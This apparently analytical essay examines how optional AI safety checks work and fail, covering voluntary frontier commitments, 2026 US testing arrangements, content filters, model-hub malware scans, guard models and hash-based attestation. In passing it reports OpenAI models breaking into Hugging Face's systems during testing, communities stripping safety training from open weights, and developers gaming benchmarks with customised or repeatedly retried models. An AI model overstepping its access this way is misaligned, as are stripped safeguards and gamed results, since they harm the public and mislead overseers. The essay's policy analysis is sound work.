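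Hurried testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report on company emails from the preceding months. According to the report, OpenAI executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks, and the company ignored staff concerns.

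Besides allowing more time before launch, developers could give evaluators access earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, since a model can do harm before anyone releases it. Developers would still have to agree to this, but it would also let evaluators do more of their work without delaying the launch and setting the developer back against its rivals.

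### Rewriting the promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, was for some time the strongest promise of this kind. It committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and the matching safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a third version without that commitment.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, explained that it put great pressure on Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because any other conclusion could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He didn't believe this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

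This has some merit. Staff will be tempted to explain away a test result that could cost their company billions, and they may report more honestly if less depends on it. A policy from 2023 was also bound to need changes as people learned more about the models. But the commitment to pause made Anthropic's tests work like a blocking check. Without it, they are closer to advisory checks, because Anthropic can continue even if it finds a danger and lacks the planned safeguards.

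Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate a promise that held back returns. Anthropic's decision fits the prediction. Karnofsky and Kaplan both cited competition, but neither mentioned investors in the explanations Gallagher reports.

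Not every revision weakens a framework. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a statement that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed the statement that September.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Google DeepMind's deleted line was a competitor-conditional clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards because of what another developer has done. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred to rivals' models in this way, some much more openly than others.

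| Company | Version | What the framework allows or compares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if another developer's model has high or critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
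| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a threat as critical only if it could not happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Compares the model with other available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Compares the model with public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Companies added or broadened these clauses over time. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic adopted the broader wording in October 2024. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause.

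The defence of relaxing a safeguard that a competitor lacks rests on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Suppose company B has released a model as capable as company A's, but without a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks. An attacker stopped by A's filter can use B's model instead, so A pays for the filter, and perhaps loses customers over it, without making anyone much safer. OpenAI says it would relax a safeguard only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic said it would also push for American regulation to reduce the total risk.

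The argument is strongest for a determined attacker, who needs only one unprotected model, and much weaker for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot without a certain safeguard gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, and A and B have 50 million users each. If only B drops the safeguard, about 50 people get the bad advice. If A drops it too, about 100 do. A second unprotected model can also increase misuse, since an attacker may be able to do more with two models with different strengths than with either alone.

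A would also have to know what B has done. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's model is harder, because some safeguards are confidential and others don't show in the model's behaviour. If A overestimates B's model or overlooks B's safeguards, A will lower its own safeguards for no good reason.

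In the repeated game between A and B, both kept checking because each feared losing the other's cooperation. A conditional clause could work as the same kind of threat, which makes these clauses look a little better. It is also at least more candid than an unconditional promise that the company would break under pressure. But the threat works only if each side can see what the other does. If a mistake leads A to relax its safeguards, B sees this and relaxes too, and neither has a reason to restore them.

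Williams and colleagues warn that with more developers, one defector could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once. Safeguards might also weaken gradually, with each company accepting a small increase in risk over what is already available. If each new release is allowed to add 5% to the existing risk, ten releases in a row could raise it by 63%. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline regulator accepting weaker safety measures from one company because another had caused more deaths.

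### The American arrangements of 2026

The US government has tried to add some outside scrutiny while leaving companies free to decline it. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and its renegotiated ones with earlier partners, provide for tests before and after release, some in classified settings. NIST said the agreements aimed to share information and encourage voluntary product improvements. The Associated Press reported that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10m a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

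The executive order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days to review a model before its release to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order sets no minimum, so a developer could give the government two days and still be within the limit. The order bars the government from using this section to create a mandatory licence, so the government can't hold a model back under it if the review takes longer than 30 days.

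The framework that followed in August is secret, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described its contents based on accounts from people who had attended briefings. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and a detailed log of who uses it. Open models are exempt, even though their developers can't recall them once the weights are released.

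Secrecy makes it harder for the framework to attract developers. Industry figures told Semafor that companies that missed the briefings might not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Secrecy also prevents customers from rewarding the companies that do volunteer. CBS News found that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did so anyway, saying that the company had submitted Astra and that the review was "productive". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them under freedom-of-information law. A customer therefore can't tell a developer that did well in the review from one that never had it, unless the developer says so and the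 customer believes it.

Companies take part because they want to be in the government's "good graces", according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This may well be a strong motive for a company that sells to federal agencies or worries about export controls, but it is a weak one for Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. If he is right, the check is less optional than it looks, but the pressure to take part depends on officials' attitudes rather than a published rule.

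Government pressure can also displace a developer's other checks. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Earlier that month Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without a British test, the first time the institute had missed one of the company's models. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but it had no power to require access to other models.

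On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company made four promises:

- to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- to have an internal team check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
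- to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It has no penalties and no supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, and it leaves open who counts as an independent auditor and what the board must do about a serious finding. None of the four promises requires a company to delay a release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a change of direction since June, when the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine models itself.

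The companies have since agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. These deadlines are an improvement on 2023, when Wang and colleagues found no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. Anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but the standards are internal to each company, and the accord doesn't require it to publish the auditor's findings.

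### Using consumer-protection law

A voluntary commitment that sets no penalties may still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often done so when companies broke their privacy policies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises the possibility that the FTC could treat breaches of the Joint Commitment the same way, because the companies made it publicly.

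An FTC deception case would be strongest when a company says it ran a check and didn't, because the claim is specific and false, and a customer may have relied on it. Such cases would do much less about the other failures. A company that promised outside testing, without saying how much, hasn't obviously deceived anyone by giving testers four days. A company that openly rewrites its policy has told customers about the change, though the FTC might object if the company had already used the old promise to sell products. A clause that makes a commitment depend on what competitors do already discloses that the commitment may not hold. Vague wording also helps the company, because the FTC would have to show that controls were not "robust" when nobody has defined the word.

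Companies might also respond by promising less. When California required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in the voluntary policy. A lawyer would probably suggest something similar to any company that faced FTC action over its public statements.

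Enforcement also depends on whether the FTC chooses to act. Duball noted that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally obtains an order against the company, and fines follow if the company violates the order. The Cato Institute worries instead that an administration could use such loosely defined promises to punish companies it dislikes.

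### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

AI companies have been making these promises for only a few years, and there is little direct evidence of whether the promises reduce harm. The chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The American trade association for chemical makers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and made participation a condition of membership. Companies committed to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years the programme had no outside verification and no explicit sanctions for companies that ignored the codes.

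*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared the toxic emissions of chemical companies that had joined the industry's voluntary programme with those of companies that had not. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Federal law already required chemical plants to report these emissions, so King and Lenox did not have to rely on what companies chose to publicise, an advantage that researchers studying AI commitments lack. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

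Companies in this comparison chose whether to belong to the association, so members may have differed from other companies in ways that the statistics missed. Toxic emissions are also routine and easy to count, unlike a rare disaster involving an AI model. Still, Responsible Care had detailed codes and a trade association behind it, which is more than the 2023 White House commitments had. The proposed industry standards body for frontier AI would have a similar structure, so it matters whether that body can expel or fine a member.

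### What voluntary regimes have achieved

The best argument for voluntary regimes is that they already exist, while President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and Congress is at an impasse. The June order led to a working framework in about two months, and the companies are due to hire auditors about three months after signing the Joint Commitment. Voluntary agreements also let companies and evaluators change the tests as soon as they find better ones, whereas a law passed in 2023 might have locked in tests that today's models have outgrown. The Cato Institute adds that companies can choose an auditor with the right expertise without waiting for the government to license one.

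Voluntary agreements have also produced real testing. Wang and colleagues credited only two companies with giving the government access to their models by the end of 2024. By May 2026, all five major American companies were doing so. SecureBio had four days to test Astra, which was too few under the AEF-1 standard, but no law required any testing.

Some of these practices may become harder to refuse. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, advised clients in June that a voluntary scheme tends to become the standard of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company, once most of an industry joins it. A developer that stayed out could then look negligent in court after an accident. This would take time, since a court would first have to hear such a case. The Cato Institute, which supports the Joint Commitment, asks what would happen meanwhile if a new frontier developer appeared, declined to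 sign, and ignored the standard.

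## Filters and scans that can be declined or switched off

Many safety checks already exist as tools that work at least some of the time, rather than as promises about what a company will do later. Model hubs scan uploaded files, cloud companies filter prompts and answers, and some developers publish small models built only to detect dangerous requests. But someone can decline each of these tools, switch it off, or proceed regardless of what it finds, and that person is often not the one who gets hurt.

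| Arrangement | Example | Who chooses | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off unless someone opts in | Access requests on a model hub | The developer | Users and the public |
| On unless someone opts out | Content filter on a cloud | The customer building a product | The customer's users and the public |
| Warning only | Malware scan on a hub | The person downloading the file | That person, and anyone whose data is on the machine |
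| Separate safeguard | Guard model published beside open weights | Whoever runs the model | Its users and the victims of misuse |

### Checks that developers opt into

The simplest opt-in measure is the model card. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face. Only 14% came with details of their training data, 18% with any information about bias, and 32% with a stated licence.

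In those figures, an abandoned student project counts the same as a famous model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, looked at downloads instead, using records for 851,000 models. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The decline is only a rough guide to the uptake of safety checks, because copyright lawsuits give developers a separate reason not to disclose their training data.

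A developer can also gate a model, which on Hugging Face means turning on access requests for it. The developer decides how strict the gate is. For gated datasets, Hugging Face accepts every request automatically unless the author switches to manual review. Longpre and colleagues note that gating often means only that users share a username and an email address. That may deter a few people and leaves a record of the rest, but it doesn't block anyone.

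Manual review can stop people from downloading a model, at least from the gated repository. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user complained of being refused a Meta model on the hub after getting it from Meta's own website. Another member explained that Meta decides these requests and that Hugging Face does not, in principle, intervene. In a second thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone still waiting for approval learned that other accounts had posted ungated copies. These are only anecdotes, but they show that a gate can do little once an approved user has reposted the model.

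### Content filters on cloud services

Customers can switch off Microsoft's filter for many models in its catalogue, but in 2024 Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* set out stricter terms for OpenAI's models. The filter graded harmful content as low, medium or high in severity, and by default it blocked medium and high. Any customer could tighten this setting, or loosen it to block only high-severity content. Turning the filter off, even partially, required Microsoft's approval.

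Only "managed" customers could apply for full control of the filters, and Microsoft was not accepting new customers into that group. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a customer posting as nonplasmic (2025) complained that the filters were too strict and that Microsoft had turned down a request to remove them. For such customers, the filters were effectively mandatory on Microsoft's cloud, though other clouds were still available.

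The same Microsoft document listed detection of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, as optional and off by default. Customers had to keep certain filters on to stay covered by Microsoft's promise to defend them against some copyright claims. This condition is a useful middle course between a default and a ban on opting out, because a customer that removes the filter takes on some of the legal risk. It works less well for harms that are unlikely to get the customer sued.

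Other cloud providers have different defaults. Amazon's Bedrock service offers guardrails that a customer must set up and attach to a model. Google left the adjustable filters for its Gemini 2.5 models off by default but kept fixed protections against material such as child sexual abuse imagery. Businesses that find one provider's filter annoying and people planning scams can therefore both look for a looser one elsewhere.

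### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Grok's developer, xAI, had already advertised a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator in 2025, when its main competitors were stricter about sexual content.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened another later that month. X first restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

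The people in the pictures had no say in the filter settings, and many of them may never have used Grok. Regulators got one company to tighten its filter within weeks, but only after users had made and shared the images. Regulators were also helped by the fact that much of this happened in public. Someone running an image model at home could have made the same pictures without a regulator noticing. Many of the users were probably on X already, so the case is better evidence that loose filters encourage misuse than that people switch providers to find them.

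### Scans that only warn

A malware scan mainly protects the person who loads the model. Many developers still save models in pickle, a format that can hold instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may carry out those instructions as soon as somebody loads the file. The person who ignores a warning about such a file is usually the first victim, so a warning that users can ignore is easier to defend here than it would be for a model that helps its user attack others.

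Hugging Face's warnings about unsafe files are often wrong. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found 9,544 pickle-based files in 10,023 repositories, each created between July 2025 and June 2026 and downloaded more than 1,000 times a month. Hugging Face's pickle scan had labelled 2,998 of these files "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and 685 had no valid result. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious, including in one with about 600,000 downloads a month.

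So every "unsafe" label in this sample of popular models was a false alarm. A user who had learned to click past the warning would have come to no harm. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, which describes a scanner from the security company JFrog, acknowledges part of the problem, noting that code in model weights isn't always malicious.

Malicious files do exist, mostly among obscure uploads. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a scanner that runs each model in isolation and monitors what it does to the computer. They tried it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Most had names that suggested people were testing the scanners, but two were real malware.

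Hugging Face's own scanners had flagged six of the 41 and part of a seventh, and had missed the other 34. In September all seven flagged models were still available to download. One was real malware that gathered information about the user's computer and sent it to an outside server. Twelve of the 34 models the scanners had missed were gone by then, though some owners may have deleted their own tests. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that a warning led anyone to remove a file.

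Reports from people seem to work better. The other piece of real malware had 108 downloads in its first three days, and Hugging Face removed it within two days of hearing about it from the researchers. Dobler (2026) reports in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that the company blocked five more models in November. Hugging Face can clearly block downloads, but its scans don't trigger a block automatically.

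Software often downloads models directly, without anyone opening their web pages. Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, found in an early review that users who downloaded models this way got no warning. By then it had scanned more than 400,000 models and found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code, 1,347 of which Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found issues in 51,700 models. Its paying customers can have threats blocked automatically, but for everyone else the scan is advisory and only adds a label.

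### What a "Safe" label means

Wrongly labelling a file as safe can do more damage than leaving it unlabelled. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues uploaded malicious test files to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, to see how it would label them. Hugging Face combines several scanners and displays the most serious result. Two of the files were in a format that none of the scanners supported, and Hugging Face labelled both "Safe". It had introduced that format itself as a more secure alternative to pickle.

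The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans files. The researchers recruited this small sample partly through social media, so the exact share means little. But if a label makes people less careful, a wrong "Safe" could leave them worse off than no label would. The hub could label unsupported files "not checked" with almost no effort.

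This isn't a reason to prefer hubs without scanners. Digregorio and colleagues compared five hubs, and only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models.

Users also treat popularity as a sign that a model can be trusted. In 2026 attackers copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model, added software that steals passwords and other data, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a similar name. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. The attackers had probably inflated the count to make the model look trustworthy. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* sensibly suggests loading models from users and organisations you trust, but this depends on recognising them.

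### Safeguards published beside open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can train the model to refuse some requests and can also publish a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026) lists guards from Meta, Google and other developers. Each is a separate download, and they range from 0.6 billion to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model).

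*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes Meta's advice to run Llama 4 inside a larger system with protections such as Llama Guard 4, but the model also runs without them. Test results for the whole system may therefore be of little use in judging a copy that someone runs on its own.

Leaving out the guard saves money. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guards need a graphics processor to run at a usable speed, and take seconds on an ordinary processor. A small company would have to pay for a second model to read everything that passes through the first, and its customers would wait longer for answers. Much of the benefit would go to people who never use its product. The company faces much the same choice as developers A and B, but it does so every day the product runs rather than once before launch.

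Training a model to refuse builds the safeguard into the weights, but people who have the weights can remove that too. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safety training, dating from January 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held the original versions of altered models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which are easier to run on home computers. If a hub deletes an original, the copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on such models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could be used for good or bad purposes. An AI classifier sorted the Hugging Face repositories, so those counts are approximate.

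Labels have also made little difference. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without the usual refusals among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. Only 16.52% of those 11,598 carried the hub's warning that they were not for all audiences, and the warning does not prevent downloads.

Convenience matters even when many copies of a model are available. The growth in applications that 10a Labs tracked followed how easy the models were to install, and it began before the surge in altered models in late 2025. A host that stops offering such a model in ready-to-run form could therefore reduce casual use, though a determined user would still find a copy.

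### DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have had optional screening for much longer. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. A careful company first compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to do both.

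Screening costs money because an expert has to review doubtful orders, and it delays some legitimate customers. A supplier that doesn't screen can be cheaper and faster. A customer refused by a careful company can try that supplier next, so the risk to the public depends heavily on the least careful supplier that will take the order.

Researchers and journalists have tested this by placing orders. In 2006 *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA by post. In a larger test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 sent them. The researchers had made some orders hard to recognise, so the 36 include both suppliers that didn't screen and suppliers whose screening failed. A legal duty to screen would address suppliers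 that don't screen, but preventing screening failures also requires better tools and regular tests.

Governments have slowly been moving towards making screening mandatory. A 2024 American framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. This puts pressure on suppliers through government spending, but privately funded buyers can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revised framework within 90 days, and the government missed that deadline. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would legally require screening in the EU. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would do the same in the United States.

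AI models are harder to control than synthetic DNA in one respect. Once a model's weights are public, a new rule can't stop people from copying them, whereas it can still stop a DNA supplier's future shipments.

### The case for leaving a choice

Some users need content that a filter would block. A security team may want a model to write attack code to test the team's own network. Doctors discuss overdoses, and content moderators have to feed abusive messages into the systems that sort them. One setting can't suit both these users and children using a homework app.

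False positives are the other main reason for caution. Ali and Case ran several conventional scanners on 10,000 models, which together flagged 565. Only eight of those were malicious, so a hub that blocked every flagged model would have stopped 557 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues describe an alternative, a loader that refuses any operation outside an approved list. In an earlier evaluation, it rejected 51 of 252 harmless models. Developers whose harmless models were blocked this often would soon move to another hub.

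Blocking becomes more reasonable as the tools improve. Ali and Case's scanner gave no false alarms on a separate set of test files, though it caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. It scans a typical model in about 12 seconds, so it causes almost none of the delay that makes developer A skip a three-week check. A hub could block files that such a scanner catches and reserve warnings for files that merely look suspicious.

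A host can meet the needs of researchers and doctors without letting everyone switch a filter off. Microsoft's approval scheme, for example, allows exceptions for known customers while keeping the filter on for the rest. Such a scheme is hard to run fairly, since it needs enough staff to read the applications and some way for customers to appeal. Legitimate customers who can't get an exemption have a good reason to choose a provider that doesn't require approval.

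Whether a default is enough depends largely on who causes the harm. Suppose 10,000 businesses use a model whose filter is on by default, and 9,500 leave it on. If the danger is that ordinary users come across bad medical advice, and the businesses have similar numbers of users, the filter protects about 95% of those users. But if the danger comes from 20 businesses that want to run scams, the filter will stop none of them, because all 20 will be among the 500 that turned it off.

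A default that customers can change is therefore reasonable for swearing in a company's chatbot, where a mistake does little harm and mostly embarrasses the company that chose the setting. It also suits many accidental harms that somebody can notice and correct. It is a poor fit for help with a biological weapon, where one user in a million could be too many and the victims had no say in the setting. A cloud company can let any customer adjust the swearing filter while keeping the weapons filter fixed in the same product.

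## How a pipeline can make a check unavoidable

Hugging Face's malware scans don't block anything by themselves. A host that wants a check to block a release has to make publishing depend on the result. It also has to make sure the result belongs to the model it is about to publish, which is harder.

### One release, step by step

Suppose the hub that developers A and B use makes its three-week check compulsory. A uploads its finished model to a private area of the hub, and the hub calculates the model's cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's files. Changing one number in the weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A therefore can't pass the check with one model and use the result for another.

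A model consists of several files, so the hash has to cover all of them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, describes its format for this, in which the publisher lists every file with its hash and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software for making and verifying these signatures. NVIDIA signs its models this way so customers can verify the weights and configuration files together.

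A's signature would show that the files came from A and that nobody had altered them since, but not that the model was safe. Apple used to rely on signatures for Mac software, and according to Malwarebytes' *Apple's notarization process fails to protect*, malware authors bought a $99 certificate and signed their malware.

So the hub sends the model to a tester, ideally one that A neither chose nor pays. If the model has to stay on A's machines, the tester can watch the test there, as long as it confirms the hash first. The tester then issues an attestation, a signed record that ties the result to this particular model. The attestation should include:

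- the hash of the model;
- the hashes of any safeguards in use, such as a filter or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message);
- the version of the test, the result and the date;
- an expiry date.

A pass needs to specify the safeguards and the test version. Otherwise, A could pass with a strict filter and then release the model without it, or present a pass on last year's easier test.

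The hub recalculates the hash of the files it is about to release, compares it with the one in the attestation, and verifies the tester's signature. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for a government agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. An independent verifier compares the hashes of the model, prompt and software with a list of approved ones. The agency signs the list and keeps it in a public log, so it can't change the list later without being noticed.

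The hub should also fail closed, refusing to publish if the attestation is missing, late or inconclusive. If it published whenever a result was late, a developer that expected to fail could gain by giving the tester slow or unreliable access. Some laws do treat a late decision as approval, which is called deemed approval. Operators of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, face the same choice. They can have an outside checker decide whether to admit a new program, and they choose in advance whether to reject or admit the program if the checker doesn't respond. When the hub fails closed, a slow tester also delays careful developers, so the hub needs more than one tester and a deadline for each.

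A's release might then go as follows.

| Day | What happens | What the hub does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A submits a model with hash 7c41 | Holds it for testing |
| 22 | The model helps with 9 of 200 requests for attack code, and the limit is 2 | Refuses it |
| 31 | A submits a repaired model with hash e09b | Holds it, because the first result doesn't apply |
| 52 | The repaired model helps with 1 of 200 new requests, and the tester signs an attestation | Approves e09b |
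| 53 | A uploads a compressed copy by mistake, with hash 52da | Refuses it, because no attestation matches |
| 54 | A uploads e09b | Publishes it |

The hub records each decision in a public log that it can add to but can't edit. The hub can leave out the requests that got past the model's training, because publishing them would help attackers.

The tester needs new requests for the second test because A may have trained the model to refuse only the nine it got wrong. The hub also shouldn't accept an added filter as a repair, because it offers weights for download and users could leave the filter out. If B passed the first time, it released its model on day 22, about a month before A. That delay gives A a strong reason to test its next model thoroughly before submitting it.

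### When the tested version is not the released one

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from a different version, which Meta's announcement described as "an experimental chat version". LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to voters (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

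That version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena later added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions. A host could have shown that the two versions differed by comparing their hashes, without having to argue about the rules.

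A hub that has a model's files can easily compare hashes, but this is much harder for someone who reaches the model through a developer's servers and sees only its answers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers that sell access this way. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

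Names that include a date are more specific, but they may not be enough either. OpenAI attaches a code to its answers that identifies the configuration behind them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. None of the names was stable enough to identify one system, even those that were supposed to refer to a fixed version. A new code may reflect a harmless change to the servers, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. Some changes under an unchanged name matter. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days.

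Safeguards can differ between services too. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's cloud runs OpenAI's models with a default filter that OpenAI's own service lacks. If a model passed a test with Microsoft's filter on, the attestation shouldn't apply to a service without that filter.

Replicate, which runs models for customers, identifies each version of a model by a hash and keeps old versions available, so evaluators can later confirm that they are using the version they tested. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other hosts and developers in their sample.

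Outsiders can also look for a substituted model by analysing its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to detect compressed models, which are cheaper to run. Programs trained to tell the compressed models' answers from the originals' were right about half the time, no better than chance. A statistical test did better on larger models, but it stopped working when the provider used the compressed model for only 20% of requests.

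*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a newer test that measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for settings that honest providers also change, and counts the answers that still look out of place. When a provider substituted another model 10% of the time, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 cases, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% for each of 26 honest services. In one case, though, it never detected an older model from the same family. It also requires the weights of the claimed model, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

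These tests are useful for spot checks, especially on resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The identity test is probabilistic, so a failure is evidence of substitution rather than proof. Still, a customer of such a reseller may well be using a model that never went through the check.

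### Retrying until a model passes

Test results depend partly on luck, so a developer gains if it can submit a model many times and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

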